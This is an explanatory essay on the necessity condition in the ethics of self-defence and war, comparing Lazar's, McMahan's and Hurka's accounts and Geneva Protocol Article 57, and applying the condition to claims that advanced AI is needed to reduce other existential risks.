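# The necessity condition in self-defence and war, and the claim that advanced AI is needed to reduce risk

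## What is the necessity condition in self-defence and war?

In the ethics of self-defence and war, the necessity condition is that a person may harm someone, or put them at risk, to stop a threat only if no available alternative offers a better balance between the harm risked and the harm averted. Versions of the condition appear in criminal law, the laws of war and just war theory, the philosophical tradition that tries to justify some wars while setting limits on all of them.

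*Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Seth Lazar, 2012) illustrates the condition with a simple case. A woman is about to kill a man without justification, and he can save himself only by killing her or breaking her leg. He must break her leg, because killing her would do more harm without making him any safer.

According to Lazar, philosophers generally agree on four conditions for justified self-defence:

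1. The defender faces an unjustified threat.
2. There is some ground for preferring the defender's interests to those of the person he harms.
3. The harm is proportionate: the threat is serious enough to justify that much harm.
4. The harm is necessary to avert the threat.

The man in the example would satisfy every condition except necessity if he killed his attacker. She threatens him without justification, she is responsible for the danger, and a threat to his life is serious enough to justify taking hers. Killing her would still be wrong, because he could have saved himself by breaking her leg.

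### Liability and the lesser evil

The condition about preferring the defender's interests needs the most explanation. An attacker also has a right not to be killed, so anyone who justifies killing her has to explain why that right does not forbid it. Philosophers give two main answers.

One justification for killing a person is that she has lost her right not to be killed. In the opening case of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a man tries to kill another out of jealousy at his success, and the victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. Killing one person to save one person does not reduce the number of deaths, so an appeal to the greater good cannot justify throwing the grenade. The usual explanation of why the victim may throw it is that the jealous man, in these circumstances, has no right against it. Philosophers call him *liable* to the harm.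 He has no complaint if the grenade kills him, nobody owes him compensation, and he may not fight back against his victim's defence.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a person liable, as one hard case shows. A careful driver with a well-maintained car loses control through no fault of her own and will kill a pedestrian unless he blows up the car with her in it. Kimberly Ferzan holds that only blameworthy people are liable, so the driver is not. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that a person is liable if she will otherwise violate the victim's right not to be killed, even if she is not acting at all. On her view the driver is liable, and so is someone the wind blows down a well onto a person trapped at the bottom. Jeff McMahan bases liability on moral responsibility, which a person can have without being to blame. On his view the driver is liable because she chose to drive knowing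 that driving carries risks, but the person falling down the well is not, because that person chose nothing.

The other answer is that the right remains but something outweighs it. The standard example is Thomson's version of a case by Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people. An engineer can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one workman, who has done nothing to lose his right to life. If the engineer may divert the trolley, that is because much greater harm would follow if she did not. Philosophers call this a *lesser-evil justification*. The workman's right still carries weight, so a slight gain in lives would not be enough, and it is commonly thought that someone owes compensation for what happens to him. It is much less clear whether the workman may resist by blowing up the switch and the engineer with it. Uwe Steinhoff thinks that he may. Helen Frowe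 thinks that he may not, arguing that morality cannot both require the engineer to turn the trolley and permit the workman to stop her.

McMahan (2016) writes in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* that a liability justification can permit a defender to inflict more harm than he prevents, whereas a lesser-evil justification permits him to inflict only significantly less. For example, an innocent person may kill several members of a gang who are trying to kill him, but the engineer may not send the trolley towards five workmen to save one. A single act may need both justifications. If a defender's grenade will injure his attacker and a passer-by, liability can justify the injury to the attacker, but the injury to the passer-by has to be the lesser evil.

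A minority adds a third ground, which explains why Lazar words his condition so loosely. Jonathan Quong, among others, argues that people may give their own lives some priority, and that this can justify killing an innocent person who threatens them, even though that person is not liable to be killed. But if people may put their own lives first, it is not obvious why a starving person may not eat a baby to survive. Defenders of the view have had to add further principles to rule out such cases.

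### Proportionate but unnecessary

Proportionality is one limit on liability. Suppose a woman, angry about tomato juice on her carpet, is about to slap her guest, whose only means of defence is a flamethrower. The woman is in the wrong and is liable to some harm, but not to being burned, so the guest has to put up with the slap.

To judge whether a defensive act is proportionate, we compare it with doing no harm and letting the threat run its course, but to judge whether it is necessary, we compare it with the other things the defender could do. Joseph and Pummer (2023), in *Rescue and Necessity*, imagine an attacker whom his victim can stop only with a large grenade, which will blow off his arms and legs. They take this to be proportionate, since the victim's life is at stake, and so the victim may use it. If the victim also has a smaller grenade that would stop the attack but blow off only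 the attacker's left arm, using the large one becomes impermissible. The attacker is as guilty as before and the large grenade does the same damage, but the victim now has a less harmful way to stop him.

Lazar uses a case to show that the comparison has to include harm to everyone. A defender can stop his attacker by shooting her in the arm or the leg. Either wound would be equally bad for her, but the shot at the leg might also hit a bystander. To show that the objection to the leg shot isn't just about proportionality, Lazar supposes that the defender is also protecting nine other people. Harming one bystander as a side effect of saving ten people might well be proportionate, but it is still unnecessary, because the shot at the arm would save all ten without harming the bystander.

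Suppose a defender can do nothing (A) or try to stop the threat in one of three harmful ways (B, C and D). Judging proportionality takes three comparisons, because each of B, C and D is compared with A. Necessity also requires comparing B, C and D with one another, which brings the total to six. Often one of these options is better than another in one respect but worse in a second, most obviously when the gentler option is less likely to work. Lazar's full analysis is largely an attempt to deal with such trade-offs.

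In this example the comparisons for necessity include every comparison for proportionality, and Lazar concludes that any necessary harm is also proportionate, provided that the defender has at least one proportionate option. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, had treated the two conditions as independent. A war can be proportionate but unnecessary when diplomacy would have achieved the same ends with less destruction. It can also be necessary but disproportionate when it is the only way to achieve some good that is too small to justify the destruction. Lazar and Hurka disagree mostly about which alternatives to compare. Hurka counts only other ways of achieving the war's benefits, which excludes doing nothing. Lazar includes doing nothing, and a disproportionate act always fails that comparison. The guest may not use the flamethrower on either view. It is her only means of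 defence, so using it is necessary but disproportionate if the alternatives are limited as Hurka limits them, and neither necessary nor proportionate if they include doing nothing.

Even on Lazar's account, harm can be necessary but disproportionate when the defender cannot avoid harming the attacker. In one of his examples, an attacker is about to break a man's wrist while the man's foot rests on a pressure pad. If the man keeps his foot there, a dart will kill the attacker. If he lifts it, a different dart will put the attacker in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot is necessary, since the only alternative does more harm and protects his wrist no better. It is disproportionate because saving a wrist does not justify putting someone in hospital for a year, and proportionality compares an act with doing no harm, even when the defender cannot choose that. Lazar concludes that the man should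 lift his foot, but as the lesser of two wrongs, not in justified self-defence.

Philosophers also disagree about whether unnecessary force wrongs the attacker who suffers it. In one example, a gunman chases his victim to the edge of a cliff. The victim has a gun, but he also has a parachute the gunman doesn't know about, so he could jump with little risk. Everyone in the debate agrees that he ought to jump. McMahan holds that a person is liable only to necessary harm, so shooting the gunman would violate his right to life. This has the awkward consequence that if the victim shoots anyway, the gunman seems entitled to shoot back. Others hold that liability depends only on what the attacker has done. On this view the gunman has no right to shoot back, but unnecessary force doesn't wrong him, or even someone who threatens others through an honest mistake. Quong and Joanna Firth take a middle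 position, that even a guilty attacker keeps a humanitarian right against serious harm that others could avoid inflicting with little sacrifice.

### Necessity in war

Just war theory applies the condition both to the decision to go to war (*jus ad bellum*) and to conduct in war (*jus in bello*). McMahan notes that both sets of principles include proportionality and necessity, so the war and each act within it must be proportionate and necessary. Lazar's entry *War* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual requirements for going to war. The war must have a just cause, a legitimate authority to wage it, a right intention and a reasonable prospect of success, and it must be proportionate and a last resort. In the usual list for conduct in war, soldiers must distinguish military targets from civilians, and their acts must be proportionate and necessary.

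Hurka points out that the requirement that war be a last resort is the necessity condition under another name. Critics of the 2003 Iraq war appealed to it when they argued that United Nations inspections could have eliminated any weapons of mass destruction just as well. Hurka's example of the condition within war is the ban on explosive bullets. An ordinary bullet effectively disables the soldier it hits, so an explosion adds to his injuries without helping to win the battle. This objection to explosive bullets holds even if the war itself is just and unavoidable.

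How much the condition demands of soldiers depends on whom they harm. On the traditional view, which Lazar takes from international law, it protects civilians by requiring soldiers pursuing a military objective to choose the feasible means that does civilians the least harm. Hurka extends it to enemy soldiers, but only as a ban on killing them wantonly or to no purpose. He thinks the principles governing conduct in war seem to permit killing an enemy soldier if doing so would bring even a small military benefit.

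On Hurka's account, the two levels are also connected. An act can be necessary only if it serves some good, and an aggressor's victories serve none, so no act by an aggressor's soldiers can be proportionate or necessary, however carefully they fight. McMahan largely agrees but keeps a crude form of the condition for these soldiers. If they have two equally effective ways of taking an objective, they ought to choose the one that harms fewer bystanders, even though they ought not to be taking it at all.

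Lazar goes further and argues that proportionality and necessity are the only items on either list that a war, or an act in war, strictly has to satisfy. For instance, a war might lack a just cause and still be the least awful thing a state could do. Hurka denies this. On his reading of the tradition, a war without a just cause is wrong even if it would have the best outcome. McMahan describes a case that counts against Hurka's view. People in one country are starving. A neighbouring country could feed them only by causing its own people great hardship, so it is justified in refusing. The starving country might still be justified in seizing the food by force, even though the people it attacked would have done nothing wrong. McMahan calls such a war both unjust and morally justified, and thinks such cases are very rare.

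### A late start

Lazar wrote in 2012 that philosophers had generally neglected the necessity condition, although they had written a great deal about the other three. He found two recent exceptions, Hurka's 2008 chapter and Daniel Statman's articles from 2008 and 2011, which in Lazar's view took the simple understanding of necessity for granted. The neglect was odd, because one prominent school of just war theorists had based civilian immunity on this condition, arguing that killing civilians is never necessary, even when they would otherwise be legitimate targets. The condition has received much more attention since. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on self-defence, as revised in September 2026, has six subsections on necessity and four on proportionality.

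The necessity condition is relevant to AI because some people who consider advanced AI dangerous also say it is needed to protect the world from other dangers. If they offer this as a reason for exposing everyone to the danger of building it, they must compare building it with the alternatives, just as the man who could have broken his attacker's leg had to consider his.

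## How are defensive options compared when they differ in harm and in chance of success?

Short statements of the necessity condition usually require a defender to use the least harmful means of stopping a threat. *Should You Stand Your Ground*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, adds in brackets the assumption that the available means would work equally well. But less harmful means often work less well, and then the rule does not determine what a defender may do. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar starts with this rule and revises it whenever a case shows that it gives the wrong answer.

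### From least harm to a trade-off

On the simplest version of the rule, a defender's act is necessary if and only if he could not have stopped the threat by harming the attacker less. Lazar's case of the shot at the leg, which endangers a bystander, shows that harm to other people must also count. But harm to a bystander can't count the same as harm to the attacker. Suppose a shot at the arm would hurt the attacker badly, while a shot at the leg would hurt both her and the bystander slightly, with less harm in total. If all harm counted equally, the defender would have to shoot at the leg. Lazar thinks this is clearly wrong, because the bystander has nothing to do with the attack.

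McMahan makes the same point in *The Limits of Self-Defense* with a case he calls Counterexample 1. A woman can stop a would-be murderer for certain either by breaking his arm or by incapacitating him without hurting him, but the second option would break a bystander's finger as a side effect. She ought to break the arm, even though a broken finger is less bad, because the attacker has made himself liable to that harm and the bystander isn't liable to any. So the rule must be that a defender inflicts the least *morally weighted* harm.

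Lazar compares the harm that options risk, rather than the harm they turn out to cause. In another of his cases, an attacker is standing next to a bystander, and the defender can either shoot the attacker in the head or throw a grenade at her. He throws the grenade. By luck, the attacker's body blocks the whole blast, the bystander is unhurt, and even the attacker survives. The grenade did less harm than a bullet would have, but throwing it was still wrong because it was very likely to do more. Lazar assesses risks as a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would, so a defender does not fail the test by overlooking a safety button he had no way of knowing about.

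The rule as stated so far ignores the chance that an option will fail. Suppose the defender can either shoot the attacker dead or disarm her, which would break one of her ribs. Shooting has a 0.9 chance of saving his life, and disarming her has a 0.5 chance. Either could work, and disarming her would harm her less, so the rule requires him to disarm her. It would require the same if disarming her had only a 0.1 chance of working, so it gives almost no weight to the defender's life.

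One remedy is a threshold, so that the defender must choose the least harmful option among those with a high enough chance of success. Any fixed probability would be arbitrary, so Lazar considers using proportionality instead. On this version, the defender may take the best chance of survival he can get by proportionate means, and he must choose a gentler option only if it gives him an equal or better chance. Killing is probably proportionate when his life is at stake, so he may shoot whether disarming the attacker has a 0.5 or a 0.85 chance of working. In the second case, he would be killing her instead of breaking her rib to raise his chance of survival from 0.85 to 0.9. Her interests count for less than his, but Lazar finds it implausible that they count for so little.

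The same version of the rule also gives bystanders too little protection. Suppose the attacker threatens two people and will use a bystander as a shield if the defender shoots. Shooting might still be proportionate, since it could save two lives. The rule then permits the defender to shoot even if this is only slightly more likely to work than disarming her, although one might think he should accept some extra danger to spare the bystander. Lazar tries softening the rule so that the defender must choose the less harmful option whenever its chance of success is similar. This handles a difference of 0.05, but any cutoff for what counts as similar faces the same sort of counterexample just beyond it.

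Lazar concludes that no threshold will work, and that the necessity condition has to directly weigh harms inflicted against harms averted. In his final version, a defensive harm is necessary if and only if, compared with every less harmful alternative, it reduces the risk to the people under threat by enough to justify the additional morally weighted harm it risks.

We can write this as an inequality. Let *I* be the morally weighted harm that an option risks inflicting, and let *A* be the morally weighted harm that it can be expected to avert. A harmful option *H* is necessary if and only if, for every available option *X* that risks less harm than *H*:

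*I*(*H*) − *I*(*X*) ≤ *A*(*H*) − *A*(*X*)

Lazar gives a version of this for two options in a footnote. *A* includes any harm the defender would suffer in carrying out an option. If shooting the attacker would kill her, and disarming her would be just as likely to work but would break her rib and the defender's arm, the question would be whether sparing the defender a broken arm is important enough to justify killing the attacker instead of breaking her rib.

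### Superfluous harm

Lazar illustrates the test by representing each option as a pair of numbers, the harm it inflicts and the harm it averts. Suppose a defender must choose between [10, 10] and [11, 10]. The second option inflicts one more unit of harm and averts nothing more, so it is unnecessary on any view. Now suppose he must choose between [10, 10] and [15, 14]. The more harmful option is also more effective, so a rule that compared only equally effective options would not exclude it. But it inflicts five more units of harm to avert four more, so it fails the test because one unit is superfluous.

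Lazar defends calling the condition "necessity". In ordinary English, one thing is necessary for another if the second cannot happen without the first. Defensive harm is rarely necessary in that strict sense, because the defender usually has some other option with some chance of working. But Lazar argues that harm that achieves too little is unnecessary in a familiar sense, because at least some of it serves no purpose.

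Lazar doesn't say how much a rib or a life should count, and he points out that real defenders never have precise probabilities. Some invented weights can still illustrate how the test applies to his earlier example. Suppose the defender's life counts for 100, the risk to the attacker from being shot counts for 30, and a broken rib counts for 1. Shooting, with a 0.9 chance of success, then inflicts 30 units of expected harm and averts 90, while disarming the attacker with a 0.5 chance of success inflicts 1 and averts 50. Shooting is necessary because it inflicts 29 more units but averts 40 more. If disarming her has a 0.85 chance of success, it averts 85 units, so shooting is unnecessary because it inflicts 29 more units to avert only 5 more. With these weights, shooting stops being necessary once disarming her has more than a 0.61 chance of success.

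The number of people at risk also matters. If the defender is protecting nine others who will die if he fails, the difference between a 0.85 and a 0.9 chance is worth 50 units, which outweighs the 29. Lazar makes this point about a shot that endangers a bystander. A gain in the chance of success counts for more when ten lives depend on it, so it can more easily justify an extra risk to someone else. If the two shots are equally likely to work, there is no gain, so the number of people being saved makes no difference.

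### McMahan's trade-off interpretation

McMahan independently developed a similar view. He contrasts it with what he calls the *traditional* interpretation of necessity, on which a defensive act is unnecessary only if some alternative would do less harm and is at least as likely to succeed. On that interpretation, proportionality may rule out the most effective option, but necessity can do so only if a less harmful option is equally effective.

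In his Counterexample 2, two culpable people are trying to kill a woman. She can kill both of them, which would give her a 99 per cent chance of survival but would not prevent them from doing her a minor injury. Or she can incapacitate them without harming them, which would certainly keep her safe from any harm but would kill a bystander as a side effect. The second option is more likely to work, protects her more completely and causes fewer deaths, so on the traditional interpretation killing the two attackers is unnecessary. But she clearly must kill them, because she may not kill a bystander to raise her chance of survival by one percentage point and avoid a minor injury.

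A defender of the traditional interpretation can reply that killing the bystander is disproportionate, as McMahan himself says, since the bystander's death is about as bad as the woman's would be and so cannot be the lesser evil. If necessity compares only proportionate options, the traditional interpretation gives the right answer. McMahan therefore offers Counterexample 3, in which both options are proportionate. Ten culpable people are about to kill a hundred innocent ones. A rescuer can kill all ten, with a 99 per cent chance of saving the hundred, or kill one, which is certain to save the hundred but will also kill two bystanders. Two deaths as a side effect of saving a hundred people seem proportionate. The traditional interpretation implies that the rescuer should choose the second option, because it is more likely to work and kills three people instead of ten. McMahan thinks the rescuer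 ought to kill the ten attackers and accept the 1 per cent risk that the rescue will fail.

McMahan's verdict depends on how much the attackers' lives count. If failure means that all hundred victims die, a 1 per cent chance of failure amounts to one expected death. So killing the bystanders kills two innocent people and saves, on average, one innocent person and nine guilty ones. If bystanders and victims count equally, his answer is right only if a guilty life counts for less than a ninth of an innocent one. Most people who accept that culpable attackers are liable to lethal force would probably give attackers' lives that little weight, or would give the bystanders extra weight because the rescuer would be killing them. McMahan does not do this calculation, and says there is no simple answer to which option is better in such cases.

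On the *trade-off* interpretation, which McMahan prefers, the necessary option is the one that strikes the morally best balance between the harm it prevents and the harm it causes. An option can be less effective than another because it is less likely to work or because it averts only part of the harm, and the balance has to take both into account. For example, a defence with a 99 per cent chance of averting all of a harm differs from one that is certain to avert 99 per cent of it. In earlier lectures, McMahan treated the trade-off as an extra principle alongside the traditional requirement, but he came to think that was a mistake.

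To balance harm against chance of success, McMahan suggests turning each question about necessity into one about proportionality. We treat the less harmful option as the default and ask whether it would be proportionate to inflict the greater harm just to avoid the default's drawbacks. In Lazar's example, the default is disarming the attacker. Compared with shooting her, this raises the defender's chance of dying by 0.4, or by 0.05 if disarming her is more reliable. Killing a murderous attacker to remove a 0.4 chance of death looks proportionate, but killing her to remove a 0.05 chance is much harder to defend when the alternative is a broken rib. In McMahan's own examples, the gentler defence would leave the victim with a bruise or with two broken legs.

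When there are more than two options, we start with the least harmful one as the default and compare each of the others with it in turn. An option is unnecessary if it would be disproportionate as an alternative to the default. If an option is morally better than the default, it becomes the new default for the remaining comparisons. This should leave the best option, or several equally good ones. McMahan concludes that all the others are unnecessary and therefore impermissible.

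### Hurka's net effects

*Proportionality and Necessity* had already set out a comparison of this kind for war. Hurka observes that alternatives to war often achieve less than war would and sometimes carry dangers of their own, so we can't apply the last resort condition just by asking which option is less destructive. Diplomacy that fails, for example, may give an aggressor time to arm, which would make the eventual war bloodier. Hurka therefore works out a net effect for the war and for each alternative by subtracting the relevant harms from the relevant benefits. The war satisfies the last resort condition only if it does better on this measure than all the alternatives. He describes necessity as the comparative version of proportionality, which considers only the war's own net effect.

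A war's net effect depends on the baseline it is compared with. If a war to remove a dictator would kill 10,000 civilians, and he would kill 100,000 if left in power, the war's net effect is to save 90,000. The obvious baseline is whatever the country would do if it did not fight that war, but Hurka thinks this needs correcting in two ways. First, the baseline must be morally permissible, because a country cannot make a destructive war for a trivial cause proportionate by planning a worse war as the alternative. Second, a country that would otherwise spend the money on its poor should not find it harder to justify a war than one that would spend it on tax cuts for the rich. Hurka therefore uses the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted.

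Hurka also restricts which benefits count. A war might end a recession, but that doesn't count in its favour, because economic growth is not the kind of good that can justify killing people. Deterring future aggressors doesn't justify starting a war on its own, but it counts as a benefit once there is some other just cause, and it can decide the comparison. Before the 1991 Gulf War, some states wanted to negotiate Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait, which would have required concessions to Iraq. The United States and its closest allies objected that this would reward aggression. In Hurka's terms, they held that a negotiated withdrawal would lack the relevant benefit of deterrence, even though it might otherwise have been the better option.

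### One best option, or several permissible ones

Hurka's comparison is almost the same as Lazar's. If we rearrange Lazar's inequality, it requires that harm averted minus harm inflicted be at least as great for *H* as for each less harmful alternative. But Hurka compares an option with every alternative, not only the less harmful ones. We can see the effect of this difference using the weights invented earlier.

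| Option | Harm inflicted | Harm averted | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disarm the attacker (0.5 chance) | 1 | 50 | 49 |
| Shoot the attacker (0.9 chance) | 30 | 90 | 60 |

Shooting has the best net effect, so it is the only option that passes Hurka's test and the best option on the trade-off interpretation. On Lazar's account, disarming the attacker also passes, because the only less harmful option is to do nothing, which is worse. Lazar's defender may therefore choose either option. He is entitled to the most effective option that passes, and Lazar expects that most people would choose it, but he may disarm the attacker instead if he is especially reluctant to kill.

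In an example from Lazar, a defender can shoot his attacker dead or behead her with a samurai sword, and shooting is more likely to work. Both acts satisfy the necessity condition, because both kill her and the only less harmful option is to let her kill him. If he can also disarm her by breaking her arm, and this is as likely to work as beheading her, then beheading her becomes unnecessary, because it does more harm without protecting him any better. Shooting her and disarming her both satisfy the condition. On Hurka's test, beheading her fails even without the option of disarming her, because shooting her does the same harm and is more likely to save him.

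Applied to self-defence, Hurka's wording has the odd result that a man who risked his own life to spare his attacker used unnecessary force. McMahan avoids part of this difficulty by noting that a victim may sometimes accept a serious injury even when she would be permitted to kill her attacker. He suspects, though, that a third party with a duty to defend her could not make that choice for her. This seems right, and it shows the limits of Lazar's permissive test. Someone defending other people might satisfy the test by choosing an option that harms the attacker less but is much less likely to save the people being defended. That choice would be wrong for some reason other than unnecessary harm to the attacker.

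McMahan raises a problem for his own method of comparing options in pairs. Option A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, because a consideration that matters in comparing A with C may not arise in the other two comparisons. He cites Larry Temkin's *Rethinking the Good* (2012) for the problem. For example, there could be a long series of options, the first of which would kill one bystander. Each later option would injure far more people than the one before it, but slightly less severely, and the last would bruise millions of people. Each option may look better than the next, which hurts many more people almost as badly. Yet the last may look better than the first, if no number of bruises is as bad as a killing.

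If moral judgments do go round in a circle like this, McMahan's method could lead to a different option depending on the order of the comparisons, and no option would meet Hurka's requirement of beating all the others. Lazar's test is less vulnerable to this problem because it eliminates an option only when a less harmful one defeats it, so the least harmful option always passes. But Lazar depends on pairwise judgments too, and his number pairs avoid such circles only because numbers can't be ordered in a circle. McMahan replies that the difficulty is quite general and may affect any method of finding the best defensive option, though a method that avoided it would probably be preferable.

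### When necessity entails proportionality

The inequality shows why, on Lazar's account, necessary harm is also proportionate whenever the defender has a proportionate option. Doing nothing, the pair [0, 0], is less harmful than any harmful option. If we compare *H* with doing nothing, the test becomes *I*(*H*) ≤ *A*(*H*). The harm inflicted must be no greater than the harm averted, which is also Lazar's condition for proportionality. The weights already include the extra protection that morality gives to bystanders, so he doesn't need McMahan's further requirement that a lesser evil be *substantially* smaller than the harm it prevents.

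The exception was the man on the pressure pad, who could not avoid doing disproportionate harm. Lazar then gives him a third option. If he presses the pad harder, a weaker dart will give the attacker a severe headache and probably save his wrist. He now has a proportionate option, so putting her in hospital becomes unnecessary. Suppose, for illustration, that a year in hospital counts as 50 units of harm, certainly saving the wrist averts 10, and the headache option inflicts 2 and averts an expected 8. Putting her in hospital then inflicts 48 more units of harm than the headache and averts only 2 more.

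This holds whatever the numbers are. If one option inflicts more harm than it averts, and a less harmful option averts at least as much as it inflicts, then the extra harm the first option inflicts must exceed the extra harm it averts. The disproportionate option therefore always fails the necessity condition.

However, the proof works only when the proportionate option is the less harmful one. Suppose every option harms the attacker, and the defender must choose between breaking her leg [5, 3], which would make him only slightly safer, and killing her [10, 12], which would almost certainly save his life. Breaking her leg is disproportionate, because it does more harm than it prevents, and killing her is proportionate. But no option is less harmful than breaking her leg, so it passes Lazar's test. His claim therefore needs a slightly stronger condition, that some proportionate option is no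 more harmful than the act in question. This condition always holds when doing nothing is an option, so the gap appears only in cases as contrived as the pressure pad. It would not arise if the test required the best net effect, because [10, 12] has a better net effect than [5, 3].

Even where necessity entails proportionality, Lazar thinks proportionality has its own role, which is to identify the options that could be permissible if the others did not exist. Necessity then selects among them. Proportionality also affects how wrong an unnecessary act is. Unnecessary but proportionate harm is still better than doing nothing, and would have been justified if there had been no better option. If the harm is also disproportionate, the defender would have done better to suffer the attack.

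### Article 57

International law requires soldiers to make comparisons like these. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting the victims of war, sets out the precautions an attacker must take. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), the Protocol came into force on 7 December 1978, and by April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by it.

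Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, goes through the article clause by clause. Among other things, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one. They must not attack if they should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the military advantage, which is a proportionality condition. Two further clauses state versions of the necessity condition:

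- Article 57(2)(a)(ii) covers the choice of weapons and tactics. Attackers must take all *feasible* precautions to avoid harming civilians, or at least to minimise the harm.
- Article 57(3) covers the choice of targets. If several targets offer a *similar* military advantage, attackers must choose the one that they can expect to endanger civilians least.

Lazar admires Article 57(3) for judging attacks by what attackers can expect rather than by how things turn out, and for weighting harms morally, with special protection for civilians and almost none for enemy soldiers. But he objects to the word "similar", which creates a threshold like the ones he rejected for self-defence. If the target more dangerous to civilians offers a definitely greater military advantage, attackers may choose it, subject only to proportionality, however many civilians they would spare by choosing the safer one.

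Lazar's example is a commander who has to kill twenty elite soldiers hiding in a block of flats with fifty civilians. Artillery would probably kill all the soldiers and many of the civilians. Snipers would endanger no civilians, but a few of the soldiers would probably escape. Lazar supposes that the soldiers are valuable enough for shelling the building to be proportionate, and concludes that Article 57(3) permits it because the two options do not offer a similar advantage. The example is not well chosen, because artillery and snipers are two ways of attacking the same target. The clause on weapons and tactics should therefore govern the choice, and that clause does not require the options to offer a similar advantage. Lazar's objection is stronger if the commander has to choose between two targets, such as a bridge in the middle of a town and a slightly less useful one in open country.

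Lazar proposes rewriting Article 57(3) so that attackers must choose the legitimate target that poses "the least feasible danger to civilian lives and to civilian objects". He suggests that a safer option is not feasible if a more dangerous one reduces the risk to the threat's victims by enough to justify the extra danger, which would bring his own test into the law. Quéguiner reads feasibility more practically. When attackers check a target, for instance, they don't have to own the most sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but they must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them.

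The same clause bears on whether soldiers must accept more danger to themselves to spare civilians. McMahan argued in 2010 that just war theory needed a new principle to answer this. Lazar thinks the necessity condition already covers it, because we have to ask whether reducing the danger to the attackers' own soldiers justifies the extra danger to civilians.

One worry about replacing "similar" with an open-ended trade-off is that unscrupulous commanders will choose weights that suit them. Lazar replies that philosophers and lawyers should argue about the correct weights, since a fixed rule imposes one set of weights without any argument for it. This is a good reply if we want to know which attacks are justified, but it is a weaker case for changing the law. Commanders can abuse a vague rule more easily than a precise one, and Lazar accepts that the laws of war have purposes besides implementing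 the morality of war.

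## What is being claimed when advanced AI is said to be needed against other risks?

People who say the world needs advanced AI to deal with other dangers usually mean general AI, which could do most kinds of intellectual work. "Needed" can mean several things, and the necessity condition tests only one of them.

### What supporters of the claim say

In April 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made one of the stronger claims that AI is needed. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, quotes him as saying that he would be very worried about society if he didn't know that something as transformative as AI was on its way, and that "I think we need the cavalry today." He doubted that people would act together quickly enough to do much about climate change, and thought that only more technology would solve it, including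 new kinds of energy developed with AI's help. He also said that researchers don't yet know enough to put a number on the risk of losing control of AI.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has claimed less. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he recalls his earlier suggestion that AI could bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development and peace. Most of these are benefits rather than protection against a threat. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he adds that faster approval of new medicines may help with biodefence, and that AI could give people better defences against threats than they have ever had. But he also expects AI to create serious biological risks soon.

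A more ambitious argument comes from *longtermism*, the view that the far future matters enormously because so many people could live in it. Some longtermists think that a world without advanced AI would stagnate. People might survive for another hundred thousand years, living much as they do now, until an asteroid or a supervolcano killed them. Preventing this, or controlling dangerous biotechnology, may take more intelligence and coordination than unaided humans can manage. Longtermists usually count any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects as an existential catastrophe, so on their view lasting stagnation would be one too, and nearly as bad as extinction. Supporters of this argument claim only that a flourishing future without AI is too unlikely to plan for, not that it is impossible.

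Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, proposed the *Faust parameter* in his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?* A person's Faust parameter is the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02.

Others have since treated this figure as a claim about reducing risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, presents the 2 per cent as the risk Aaronson would accept in exchange for the hope that AI will save us from other threats. Aaronson did not define it that way. In his post he asked whether AI could help with crises such as climate change and war, but answered "I don't know".

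Häggström's version is closer to Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written the following month. Aaronson says there that even before AI he thought an existential catastrophe this century much more than 2 per cent likely, because of nuclear war, climate change or the collapse of ecosystems. He gives a probability of about 2 per cent that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher probability that it will do so in saving humanity. He therefore favours going ahead with extreme caution. The 2 per cent is his estimate of the danger, not his Faust parameter, which is the danger he would tolerate. In *On being wrong about AI*, he later narrowed the estimate to the classic scenario in which a superintelligent AI destroys humanity in pursuit of some pointless goal. He joked that he had reached it by taking the geometric mean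 of his most worried friends' 50 per cent and everyone else's 0.1 per cent.

Aaronson's best argument for going ahead is an analogy with nuclear power. Activists opposed it in the 1970s and 1980s because they were worried about meltdowns, waste and weapons. He argues that by making nuclear power slow and expensive to build, they increased the world's reliance on fossil fuels and so helped cause the climate crisis. Whether or not this is fair to the activists, they should have compared nuclear power with the fuels people would burn instead, not with a world free of its dangers. Critics of AI make the same mistake if they assume that a world without it would be safe.

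### Three readings of "needed"

Someone who says that we need advanced AI to reduce other risks could mean any of these:

1. Building it would leave humanity safer than doing nothing about those risks.
2. Building it offers a better balance of harm risked and harm averted than any other available option.
3. Nothing else would work.

Whether building advanced AI is safer than doing nothing is a question of proportionality. Hassabis described DeepMind's principles in these terms when he told Perrigo that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. A Faust parameter, the most danger a person would accept for a given benefit, is also a limit on proportionality, and it doesn't establish whether the danger is necessary. If building AI more slowly would bring the same benefit at a risk of 1 per cent, a risk of 2 per cent would be unnecessary, even for someone willing to accept 2 per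 cent if there were no other way.

Häggström begins with an example about proportionality. A taxi driver offers to jump a drawbridge that has started to open, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Saving five minutes is obviously not worth that risk. If one of the passengers were bleeding to death and the hospital were on the other side of the canal, the jump might be worth the risk, and we would then have to ask whether there was another bridge.

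The necessity condition concerns the alternatives to a harmful act. Building general AI as soon as possible is probably the most dangerous proposed response to these risks, so Lazar's test and Hurka's both require comparing it with all the others. The difference between the two tests therefore hardly matters here.

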